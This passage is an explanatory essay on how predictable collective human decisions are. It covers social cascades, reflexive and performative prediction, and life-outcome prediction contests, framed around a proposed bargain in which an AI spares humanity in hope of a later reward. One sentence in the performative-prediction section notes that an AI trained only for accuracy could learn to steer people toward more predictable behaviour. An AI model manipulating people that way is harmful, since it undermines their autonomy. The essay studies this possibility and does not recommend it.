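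If this pattern is general, learning more about individuals may help little until the modeler knows enough about them, and may then help a great deal. A superintelligence might reach that point where human researchers cannot. But Granovetter warns that Dozier could not have measured some of the facts until after the women had made their choices, so this was not a real forecast.

### The same choice in parallel worlds

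Researchers can rerun small collective decisions to see how often the outcome changes, which they can't do with an event like the Iranian revolution. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

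Different songs won in different worlds, so individual tastes did not simply average out. Social influence made the most popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs these would be. Both effects grew when the website strengthened the influence by ranking songs by downloads. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

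Quality still mattered. The songs judged best by the people who chose independently rarely did badly, and those judged worst rarely did well. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for quality had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads, compared with roughly 10% for a random song, but much still depended on luck. A repeat of the experiment gave similar results with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes differed considerably from those of the original participants.

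People may be less willing to follow strangers on something they care about than on the choice of a free song. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design for political questions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In two experiments with 4,581 people, Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with various statements, most of which had no familiar party line. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far, while a control group answered without this information.

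Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more when people could see what others thought, but which party took which side varied between worlds. For example, Democrats favored using AI to catch online criminals in one world, while Republicans favored it in another. The issues that divided the parties most were the least predictable. Macy and colleagues suggest that some deep party divisions in the real world could have gone the other way if a few early supporters had been different.

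A promise to an AI would have no familiar party line either, so a modeler might not be able to predict which party would favour keeping it. However, the experiments measured the gap between the parties, and total support can vary much less than the gap. If two parties of equal size swap positions, total support for the policy stays the same. The swap would matter most if the party in power made the decision.

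### How accurately anyone could predict a cascade

Songs and opinions spread in experiments with a few thousand people. Martin and colleagues studied cascades on a larger scale, on Twitter, where people repost messages that others then repost. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, and tried to predict how often people would repost each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, using only information available before each post appeared.

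Facts about a post's content, such as its topic and how widely the same link had spread before, predicted the post's spread with an R-squared below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how widely that person's earlier posts had spread raised the R-squared to 0.42, and to 0.48 for posts with complete data. The spread of earlier posts alone predicted almost as well as all the facts together. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is luck.

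That inference is weaker than it was in 2016. Their models had little information about a post beyond a rough topic, taken from the title of the linked page. A current language model can read the whole article and judge whether it is funny or shocking, so the plateau may partly reflect crude measurement.

To find out how much luck would limit a forecaster with better information, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million people. Each message had a contagiousness, R, which is the average number of further people each reposter causes to repost it. They started 1,000 cascades from the same person with the same contagiousness and measured how much the sizes varied. The table shows the best R-squared a forecaster could reach.

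| Messages and the forecaster's knowledge | Best R² |
|---|---|
| All messages equally contagious (R of 0.2 to 0.3), and the forecaster knows R exactly | 0.93 |
| R averages 0.2 and varies by 15% between messages, and the forecaster knows each R exactly | 0.60 |
| R is 0.3, and the forecaster's estimate is typically off by 20% | 0.80 |
| R is 0.3, and the forecaster's estimate is typically off by 30% | below 0.60 |

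It may seem odd that variety hurts a forecaster who knows every R exactly. The likely reason is that variety produces a few highly contagious messages, whose cascades are large and erratic. In a simple network, the expected size of a cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

The size is 10 people if R is 0.9 and 20 if R is 0.95, so a forecaster who mistakes one value for the other will be wrong about the size by a factor of two. When R is 0.2, the same error of 0.05 hardly changes the size.

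The simulation uses a random number to determine whether each person reposts a message, but in reality that depends on facts such as whether she was looking at her phone at the time. A modeler who knew millions of such facts could beat the simulated ceiling, but would need to know them before the message went out.

Forecasts improve greatly once a cascade has begun. Someone who knows a film's opening-weekend revenue can predict its total revenue much better than someone who has only seen the film. A superintelligence in contact with a society could therefore wait for early signs and revise its forecast, but the AI in Matolcsi's proposal could not.

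### When influence corrects itself

An option that gains a lead by chance does not always keep it. Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), reanalysed experiments in which participants saw information that at first heavily favoured a worse option. The better options gained popularity in every experiment. He then ran a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle, and the better option eventually won every time.

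An earlier experiment by Salganik and Watts gave a more mixed result. They reversed the download chart in their music market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking partly came true for most songs, but the very best songs regained their popularity.

A simple example shows what determines whether individual differences cancel out or cascade. Suppose 60% of people would choose option A if they didn't know what anyone else had chosen, and being in the lead adds some percentage points to an option's support. Option B then gets ahead by luck.

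- If a lead is worth 5 points, the next person still chooses A with a probability of 55%. A catches up, takes the lead, and settles at 65%.
- If a lead is worth 15 points, the next person chooses A with a probability of only 45%. B stays ahead, although most people would have preferred A.

A lead can lock in the less popular option only if it shifts people's choices by more than the gap between their independent preference and an even split, which is 10 points here. Later experiments on matters of fact, preference and taste found much the same. The outcome locked in when the effect of a narrow lead was larger than the difference in appeal, and corrected itself when the effect was smaller.

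Van de Rijt thinks correction is the usual result, so anyone who attributes a bad book's lasting success to social influence has to explain why the influence was so strong. If so, a modeler could predict where a society ends up from people's independent preferences alone. But correction takes time, and a referendum may come while the wrong side is still ahead. Some groups also start with most people mistaken about a question of fact, and social influence then tends to make the error worse.

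### Which decisions are likely to cascade

Influence is weaker when people can choose in private. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, where nobody can reward or punish him for his vote. Friends and news can still persuade him beforehand, but he can vote safely without waiting for others to act first. People who join a revolution have no such protection, so secret ballots should be easier to predict than revolutions, even in the same country.

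Lopsided preferences also make a vote easier to predict. If 80% of people would independently vote to keep a promise, an accidental lead for the other side would last only if it shifted the vote by more than 30 points. Influence will more often strengthen the majority and make the forecast safer. If only 51% would vote to keep it, a lead that shifted the vote by two points could decide the result for whichever side got ahead first.

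When a society decides the same question repeatedly, the effects of chance events have time to fade. In 1959, 67% of the Swiss men who voted rejected women's suffrage in national elections, and in 1971, 66% accepted it. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893. Someone in 1900 who predicted that nearly every democracy would eventually do the same would have been right, but would have had little chance of predicting the year for each country.

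Whether individual differences cancel out or cascade in Matolcsi's bargain depends on whether future humans decide separately or together. If those who want to pay can do so out of their own shares, the total payment is the sum of many separate choices, and individual differences will largely cancel unless donors copy each other. If the whole civilization has to hold one vote and opinion is closely split, who speaks first could decide the result. A civilization that could reconsider the question many times would be easier to predict than one that voted once, provided it could not take the planets back.

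Researchers can test whether individual differences cancel out or cascade in present-day societies. The most direct way is to tell a random half of a sample which side is ahead, ask everyone how they would vote, and compare the difference between the two halves with the size of the majority in the half that was not told. If the halves differ by two points and the majority is 20 points above an even split, a cascade is unlikely to reverse the result.

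Another way is to compare similar groups. In towns where 1,000 people vote independently on an evenly divided question, results should typically differ from the average by about 1.6 points. If they typically differ by 8 points, the variance is about 26 times what independent choices would produce, so something is making people within each town vote alike. That could be influence, but it could also be a shared cause. Granovetter recalls Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain. A modeler can allow for a shared cause, whereas a cascade might depend on who happened to move first. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because rain reaches everyone at once while influence spreads from person to person.

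An AI could not run either test on a civilization that does not exist yet. It could measure how strongly people today follow one another on unfamiliar questions, but it would have to guess whether their descendants would vote in secret, how evenly they would be divided, and how many chances they would get to change their minds.

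## What happens when people react to predictions about themselves

In a cascade, people react to what others have already done. They can also react to a forecast of what they will do, and the outcome then depends partly on the forecast. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Astronomers do not have this problem when they predict an eclipse, because publishing the date does not change when the eclipse happens.

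The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and his enemy Professor Moriarty pursues him. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was futile because any forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about. He believed the same of predictions about society in general.

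In Morgenstern's chase, a forecast fails because people react to it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the reverse, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes depositors rush to take out their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

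Two papers in 1954 argued that forecasters can avoid Morgenstern's trap by allowing for people's reaction in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and let f(p) be the share she gets once voters have seen it. The forecast is right if

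p = f(p).

A value of p that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. At least one exists if f is continuous, which means that tiny changes in the forecast never make the vote jump. If the pollster publishes 0%, the candidate cannot do worse than forecast, and if he publishes 100%, she cannot do better. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or more when p is 0% and zero or less when p is 100%. Because the difference changes continuously, it must equal zero for some p from 0% to 100%.

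Suppose that some voters like to back a winner, and that f(p) = 0.40 + 0.25p. Then

p = 0.40 + 0.25p, so p = 0.40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.533.

If the pollster publishes 53.3%, the candidate gets 53.3%, but if he publishes 50%, she gets 52.5%. If he could then rerun the election with 52.5% as his forecast, she would get 53.1%, and each further round would cut the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size.

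When people react only weakly to a forecast, a forecaster can almost ignore the reaction. For example, suppose a candidate would get 51% if nobody published a forecast, and her vote rises by one point for every ten points the published forecast puts her above 50%. The fixed point, meaning the forecast that is still correct after publication, is 51.1%. If voters prefer the underdog and her vote falls by one point instead, the fixed point is 50.9%.

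However, the pollster has to know f before he publishes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. In the 53.3% example, suppose that the candidate would get 50% without a forecast and that only half the voters believe the pollster. Then f(p) = 0.45 + 0.125p, and the fixed point falls to 51.4%. If the pollster still publishes 53.3%, his forecast will be 1.7 points too high. A superintelligence could estimate f from thousands of past elections, but it would have little data for a new kind of question, or for an audience that had never heard a forecast from a superintelligence.

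The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not validly apply a theorem about continuous quantities to votes, which come in whole numbers. He had a low opinion of such borrowing in general, and wrote in an introduction reprinted as *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* that in many academic circles nothing silences a colleague better than a deep mathematical theorem. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection to Simon in 1998, insisting that the theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. He was replying by letter to the economist Steven Durlauf, who thought the objection missed the point.

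Aubert and Barrow's objection makes little difference for large elections, although they are right about the theorem. If a million people vote in the 53.3% example and the pollster forecasts 533,333 votes, the formula gives 533,333.25, so he is right to the nearest vote. It matters more whether the total changes gradually as the forecast changes, and no theorem can establish that because it depends on how people react.

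### Forecasts that cannot come true and forecasts that choose the outcome

If a group always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast, there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that remains correct once it is announced. Announcing a probability instead does not solve the problem. Suppose the group votes no whenever the announced chance of "yes" is above 50%, and votes yes otherwise. Counting a yes vote as 100% and a no vote as 0%, any probability the forecaster announces will be at least 50 percentage points from the outcome.

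Ordinary elections can contain a milder version of this. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, offered a counterexample to Simon based on the observation that 50% is a natural place for a jump, because the forecast winner changes there. Suppose a candidate is on course for 52% until a forecast shows her winning, at which point four voters in every hundred decide that she no longer needs them. Any forecast above 50% then gives her 48%, and any other forecast gives her 52%, so no forecast comes true. If only one voter in a hundred deserted her, a forecast of 51% would be correct. A jump therefore rules out a correct forecast only when it is large enough to wipe out her margin above 50%, which is more likely in a close contest.

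In other situations, more than one forecast would come true. Suppose that 5% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money in a normal week, and that the bank has enough cash to repay 20%. Depositors will all try to withdraw their money if they expect more than 20% to do so; otherwise, only the usual 5% will. A trusted forecaster would be exactly right whether they announced 5% or 100%, but announcing 100% would ruin the bank.

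Palacio-Vera calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers". In his model, a group made up only of trackers may be impossible to forecast privately, because the result depends on expectations that can shift suddenly. A public forecast can still be right if everyone believes it, because it sets those expectations. Drivers choosing between two routes are the opposite type, which he calls "hermits", because each wants the road that others avoid. If everyone expects route A to be busy, it will be empty. If drivers correct their expectations by the full error after each mistake, they keep switching between the two routes forever, but if they correct only part of the error, they settle into a stable split.

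Institutions can also remove an unwanted fixed point. Since 1934 the US government has insured bank deposits up to a limit, so insured depositors have little reason to care whether others are withdrawing. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, compared with nine insured banks in 1934, although many of the weakest banks had already closed by then.

Predictions about whether people will keep a collective promise could also have two fixed points. If people are willing to give up some of their planets only when they expect most others to do the same, they may all do so or all refuse. The AI in Matolcsi's bargain could not determine which happens by announcing that they will keep the promise, because they live in a future it cannot reach.

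### A chooser determined to prove the forecaster wrong

Scriven's main argument is about forecasts that nobody announces. He imagines a chooser who would rather surprise the forecaster than pick the option she would otherwise like best. She also knows everything that the forecaster knows about her, and has time to work out what follows from it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the forecaster's information implies that she will choose A, and that this is true.
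2. She has the same information, so she can work out that he expects A.
3. She therefore chooses something else, which contradicts the first step.

Scriven concludes that the information either implies nothing about her choice or implies something false. Keeping the forecast secret would not help, because she can work it out herself. He adds that learning more about her would not help either, as long as she learns it too.

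Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that the forecaster and the chooser can both finish their calculations against each other. The forecaster has to calculate what the chooser will do, which includes her calculations about him, while she has to calculate what he will calculate. The more work one of them does, the more the other needs to do. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any chooser there could be a forecaster powerful enough to finish, and that for any forecaster there could be a chooser powerful enough to escape prediction, but they see no reason to think that both could finish against each other. The forecaster can predict the chooser if only he finishes, and has to guess if he cannot finish.

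On their account, a stubborn human could do little to thwart a superintelligence's predictions, because the human could not reproduce its reasoning in a lifetime. The superintelligence may lose this advantage against a society that has its own superintelligence, like the one in Matolcsi's bargain, because that society could probably reconstruct the early AI's reasoning.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Anyone who can program a computer could build one, even in a world where the past fixes everything that happens. A forecaster that has to tell the box its forecast will always be wrong, however much it knows about the past and however fast it calculates.

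Yet a bystander can easily predict the box. After hearing the forecaster tell it "green", the bystander can be sure that it will flash red, as long as the bystander doesn't tell the box this second prediction. The forecaster fails because its announcement helps cause what the box does. Ismael notes that such effects are negligible when predicting the tides but very disruptive when predicting people.

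Few voters behave like the box, and Scriven himself says that a pure wish to defy forecasts usually plays no part in elections. Voters change their minds because they learn something about other voters from a forecast. Someone who prefers a small party might vote for a larger one when the race is close, and go back to the small party when a forecast shows that the result is safe. A modeler can study this kind of reaction and allow for it, as Simon proposed.

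But Scriven thinks Simon's method works only because the pollster knows, and the voters don't, how they would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one. A single rich opponent could repeat the poll, work out the same answer and spend money to make the forecast fail.

### Secret forecasts and actions that give them away

A superintelligence could avoid these problems by keeping its forecasts secret, unless people can work them out from its actions. It gains from a forecast only if the forecast changes what it does, so using one may reveal it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to insure his car. The agent never mentions a prediction, but the man knows that the agent expects him to have another accident. He may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

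During the Second World War, the British learned from decoded German and Italian messages where supply ships would be in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a ship, they often sent a plane to "find" it, so that the enemy would blame the plane and keep using the same codes. Scriven concludes from such cases that someone with a secret source of good forecasts should save it for when the gain is very large, because using the source may destroy it.

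Matolcsi's bargain reveals the AI's forecast by design. When an AI spares its humans in the hope of a reward, the people running the simulation can see that it thinks the reward is likely enough to justify sparing them. They then decide whether to reward it, knowing that it counted on them. So the AI has to look for a fixed point by predicting whether people would still reward it after learning that it expected them to. Some would feel more obliged because the AI trusted them, while others would see an easy chance to keep their planets.

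### Learning from data that the forecaster has changed

Reactions to forecasts and policies also make the data a modeler learns from less reliable. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976. In British records from 1861 to 1957, wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and many economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms who come to expect inflation raise their wages and prices in advance, and then inflation no longer creates jobs. In the United States, unemployment was 3.5% and inflation 5.5% in 1969, but by 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation 9.1%. A jump in oil prices caused part of both increases, but the old pattern also no longer held.

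Lucas concluded that economists cannot judge a new policy from past patterns, because those patterns depend on what people expected under the old policy. They need to know what stays the same when the policy changes, such as what people want. His critique also applies to promises. An AI could study how often governments have kept their word, but if it starts giving planets to anyone who looks trustworthy, people who never intended to keep a promise will have a reason to make one.

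Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with such shifts by retraining the model on the latest data. But the new model also changes people's behaviour, so they have to retrain again.

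Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles down. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people produce once the model is in use. The answer depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ.
- γ measures how sharply the model's average error rises, at the least, as θ moves away from its best value.
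- β measures how quickly, at the most, the slope of the error can change as θ or the data change.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The pollster whose voters like a winner has ε = 0.25, so each repetition cut his error to a quarter of its previous size.

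The model at which retraining stops is "performatively stable", which means no other model would do better on the data this one produces. It is not always the model with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds shift towards whatever the model predicts. Suppose the model gives heads a chance of 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is then 0.7 + 0.2θ.

| | Chance the model gives | True chance | Average squared error |
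|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Model with the smallest error (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The second model's forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An AI trained only to make accurate forecasts could therefore learn to steer people toward more predictable behavior.

Convergence is much harder to guarantee when people react strongly or suddenly. Some public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. The help makes the forecasts wrong by improving students' chances, as the schools want, but the resulting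 jump in graduation rates at the cutoff violates the condition for convergence.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for more problems than retraining on the latest round alone. But Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof that, once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding the equilibria of complicated games. Nobody knows a fast method for that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So a superintelligence might know exactly how people would react to every forecast and still be unable to compute one that stays right after they react. This matters most when many quantities depend on one another. For a single continuous quantity such as a vote share, a computer can find the fixed point to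 within a millionth in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the range.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They prove that a suitable mixture is always stable on average, however people react. In the earlier example, the group votes no when the announced chance of "yes" is above 50%, and yes otherwise. A forecaster who announces 50% or 51% at random will see "yes" about half the time, and no fixed number would have fitted those results much better. But he has learned nothing about any particular vote, and his Brier score of about 0.255 is slightly worse than the 0.25 he would get by always answering 0.5.

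The example helps to explain a surprising claim by Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. Perdomo also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A forecast can match the average perfectly and still be useless, or correctly predict a default that it helped to cause.

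All of these methods need many rounds, and the original theory assumes that people react to the same model in the same way each time. They would be little help with a one-time decision about paying an AI.

### Whether election forecasts change turnout

Newspapers used to report mostly what share of voters supported each candidate. Many now also report each candidate's chance of winning, which looks much more decisive. A candidate with a narrow expected lead can have a high chance of winning, as Clinton did in Gelman and King's 1992 forecast. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasts of the chance of winning discourage people from voting. In one experiment, people who saw these forecasts became more certain about the result than people who saw the expected vote share, and many misunderstood the number. In another, participants in a game where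 voting for their team cost them money voted less often when the forecast gave one side a very high chance of winning. Forecasts of vote share had little effect.

Critics doubt that these results carry over to real elections. Participants in the game had no reason to vote except to win money, whereas many real voters see voting as a duty. It is also unclear what voters would believe without the forecasts. In 2016 the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning while many commentators treated her victory as certain, so someone who read that forecast may have become less complacent.

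Stronger evidence comes from France. Until a reform in 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the result on the mainland. Morton and colleagues (2015) compared turnout before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. But an exit poll is close to a final result, so an ordinary forecast should have a smaller effect.

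Lower turnout changes the result only if one side loses more votes than the other. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and a confident forecast keeps 2% of her supporters and 1% of her opponent's at home. Her share falls to 51.7%. A drop that small wouldn't change the result of most elections, but it could decide a very close one.

A forecast may have a larger effect on a single official. On 28 October 2016 James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress that his agents were looking at newly discovered emails in their investigation of Clinton. He later wrote that expecting her to win may have influenced his decision, because he worried that concealing the matter would make her presidency look illegitimate. Some analysts think she lost the election because of his letter. If they are right, widespread confidence that she would win may have contributed to her defeat, and no study of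 ordinary voters would have revealed this effect.

Political scientists still disagree about which way forecasts push voters. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, they dispute whether early leaders usually pull further ahead or the runner-up catches up, and the answer may depend on the country and the kind of election. The disagreement suggests that the effect is usually modest, because a strong effect in one direction would be easy to see.

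### Choosing to be unpredictable or predictable

Morgenstern returned to Holmes and Moriarty in 1944, in a book on game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann. They assigned a value to each outcome and found that both men should choose at random. Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with the same probability. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and neither man can do better by guessing what the other is thinking.

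Choosing at random protects a weak player from a far more intelligent one. If someone uses a random device to pick among n options with equal probability, no forecaster can be right more than one time in n on average. If the device is quantum, the forecaster's error is aleatoric on the usual view of physics, so more data would not reduce it. In Scriven's example, an attacker chooses between two cities, and the defender can protect only one. Protecting the right city stops the attack 75% of the time, so if the attacker chooses at random, the defence works 37.5% of the time. With five cities, this falls to 15%.

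Using a random device to make a choice sometimes leads to a worse option, so people have reason to do it mainly against opponents who would exploit a correct forecast. Someone who makes a promise, by contrast, benefits from being predictable, because nobody will give up anything in return for a promise she seems as likely to break as to keep.

People who want others to trust them often work to become predictable. A borrower offers her house as security, knowing she could lose it if she stops paying. In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to give its central bank a formal inflation target. If firms and workers expect the bank to hit the target, they set prices and wages to match, which makes the target easier to hit. A central bank could sometimes gain by surprising them, but they would trust its next announcement less.

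People often gain by hiding their intentions in revolutions, wars and financial markets, so evidence from these settings may make promises look less predictable than they are. If humanity wanted an AI to rely on its promises, it would try to make its intentions clear. It could debate its promises in public, pass laws early and record its reasons.

However, the people who benefit from being predictable may not be the ones who have to pay. Humanity benefits from the AI's trust when the AI decides whether to spare it, but the payment could be due centuries later, when breaking the promise would let humanity keep many planets. A later generation may also be able to repeal an earlier one's laws. It would be easier to predict whether the promise would be kept if the earlier generation set up a fund that paid automatically, without another vote, because the AI would then have to predict only whether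 anyone would stop the payment.

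## What prediction challenges on life outcomes found

Contests to predict life outcomes show how well modelers do without the problem of reflexivity, because people cannot react to forecasts they never hear. A nine-year-old in a survey, for example, is never told what grades an algorithm expects her to have at 15. The organizers give every team the same data and target, and score them on cases that no team has seen. If every team does badly, one team's mistakes cannot be the reason.

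### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik and colleagues ran the best-known of these contests in 2017. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and the children themselves, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. Researchers had already based more than 750 journal articles on the data. The 160 teams received the records up to age nine for all 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes measured when the child was 15, and they had to predict these for the other half.

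Nobody predicted the six outcomes well. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best holdout R-squared as 0.23 for material hardship (trouble paying for basics such as food and rent) and 0.19 for the child's grades. The best scores for the child's perseverance, eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training were between 0.03 and 0.06.

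A simple benchmark beat many of the teams and did almost as well as the best of them, even though the teams had thousands more variables and the best machine-learning methods of the time. The benchmark used only four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age nine.

The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. One reason is that when the data contain little information about an outcome, a good model's predictions all stay near the average. With an R-squared of 0.19, the spread of a calibrated model's predictions is 0.44 times the spread of the actual grades (√0.19), while its typical error is 0.9 times the spread of the grades (√0.81). Two such models based on completely unrelated patterns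 would typically differ by 0.62 times the spread of the grades (√0.38), so they would also be closer to each other than to the truth.

Averaging the predictions is a better test of whether the teams had found different patterns. The average of those two unrelated models would have an R-squared of 0.285. But when Salganik and colleagues combined the teams' predictions, accuracy barely improved, so the teams had mostly found the same patterns. The teams also made their largest errors on the same children, usually those with very high or very low grades. Either the data contained few other patterns, or nobody in 2017 had a method that could find them.

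Salganik and colleagues claim only that these outcomes were hard to predict in this setting, which had several limits:

- The contest covered six outcomes in one group of children, born at about the same time in one country.
- The families reported all the outcomes themselves. If a child misremembers her grades, even a perfect prediction of her real grades will look wrong.
- To protect the families' privacy, the organizers left out genetic data and information about where the families lived.
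- Six years passed between the last records and the outcomes, and much can happen to a child in that time.

### Two children with the same record

To judge whether a superintelligence would have done better, we need to know how much of the error came from the modelers and how much from the data. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) separates these two sources of error.

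Suppose that two children have identical records at age nine, and that at 15 one has an average grade of 2 and the other has a 4, the highest possible. A modeler cannot tell them apart, so it has to give both the same prediction, f. Its average squared error is

[(2 − f)² + (4 − f)²] ÷ 2 = 1 + (f − 3)².

The best prediction is 3, which leaves an error of 1. A modeler who predicts 3.5 has an error of 1.25 and could remove the extra 0.25 by reasoning better, but no amount of computing power can remove the remaining 1.

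The same split holds for any number of children. Let Y be a child's actual grade, and let m be the average grade of all children with the same record. Then Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f), and squaring both sides gives

(Y − f)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − f) + (m − f)².

Now average over all the children with that record. The middle term disappears, because m − f is the same for all of them and Y − m averages to zero. This leaves

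average squared error = (variance of Y among children with the same record) + (m − f)².

For a yes-or-no event, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is irreducible error and the second is learning error.

Now suppose somebody adds a survey question about whether a neighbour helps the child get ready for school, and only the child who will get a 4 answers yes. The best predictions become 2 and 4, and the irreducible error falls from 1 to 0. But the modeler also has to learn that help goes with high grades. If they conclude the opposite and predict 4 and 2, their average squared error is 4, which is worse than when they could not tell the children apart.

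"More data" can therefore mean different things, with different effects:

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More people, same questions | Stays the same | Falls |
| More questions, same people | Falls or stays the same | May rise |
| Better model, same data | Stays the same | Falls |

Extra questions can raise learning error because the number of possible sets of answers grows so quickly. Just 33 yes-or-no questions allow 8.6 billion sets of answers, more than the number of people alive. The teams had data on the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who narrows the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and assumes that they interact only in pairs. A machine-learning model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities.

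This makes the contest weaker evidence for a low ceiling on prediction. Almost certainly no two children had identical records, so nobody could observe the irreducible error directly, and learning error may explain much of the poor result. A modeler that already understood how children's lives unfold would need fewer examples. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge and think it unclear whether anyone ever will. A superintelligence that acquired it could score higher without any new data.

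### What 40 families told the interviewers

To find out what the algorithms had missed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. The table shows four of the children, whose names the researchers changed.

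| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the algorithm did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the last survey, and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term studying in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents and aunt supported the family |
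| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

These errors have three sources. The events in Bella's and Charles's lives happened after the records ended at age nine, so no survey up to then could have included them. Lola already had her helpers, but nobody had asked about them. Hennessey had answered a question about how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest of the four answers was "not very close", which many children in much calmer homes may also have chosen. All three produce irreducible error, because they make children with the same records turn out differently.

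Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing survey questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The facts that mattered were often peculiar to one child. One boy's landlord took an interest in the family and built him a gym in the basement, and a wealthy family from another state mentored another child. A survey would have to be enormous to capture all such facts, and a modeler would then need data on far more children to learn how each fact relates to the outcome.

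A weakness of the interviews is that people can find a story to explain almost any outcome once they know it. Some children's grades don't fall after their father dies. To learn how much her father's death lowered Bella's grades, researchers would have to compare her with many similar children, including those whose fathers lived. The stories show what kinds of information were missing, but not how much each kind would have improved the prediction scores.

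Charles's case also shows how much a prediction's accuracy can depend on when researchers measure the outcome. His mother soon banned him from the basement, and he told the interviewers that he got As in later years. A prediction of his average grade over several years would probably have been much closer. Similarly, a vote held on one day can reflect an unusual public mood, which has less effect on the policy a country follows over 20 years.

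### How permanent "irreducible" error is

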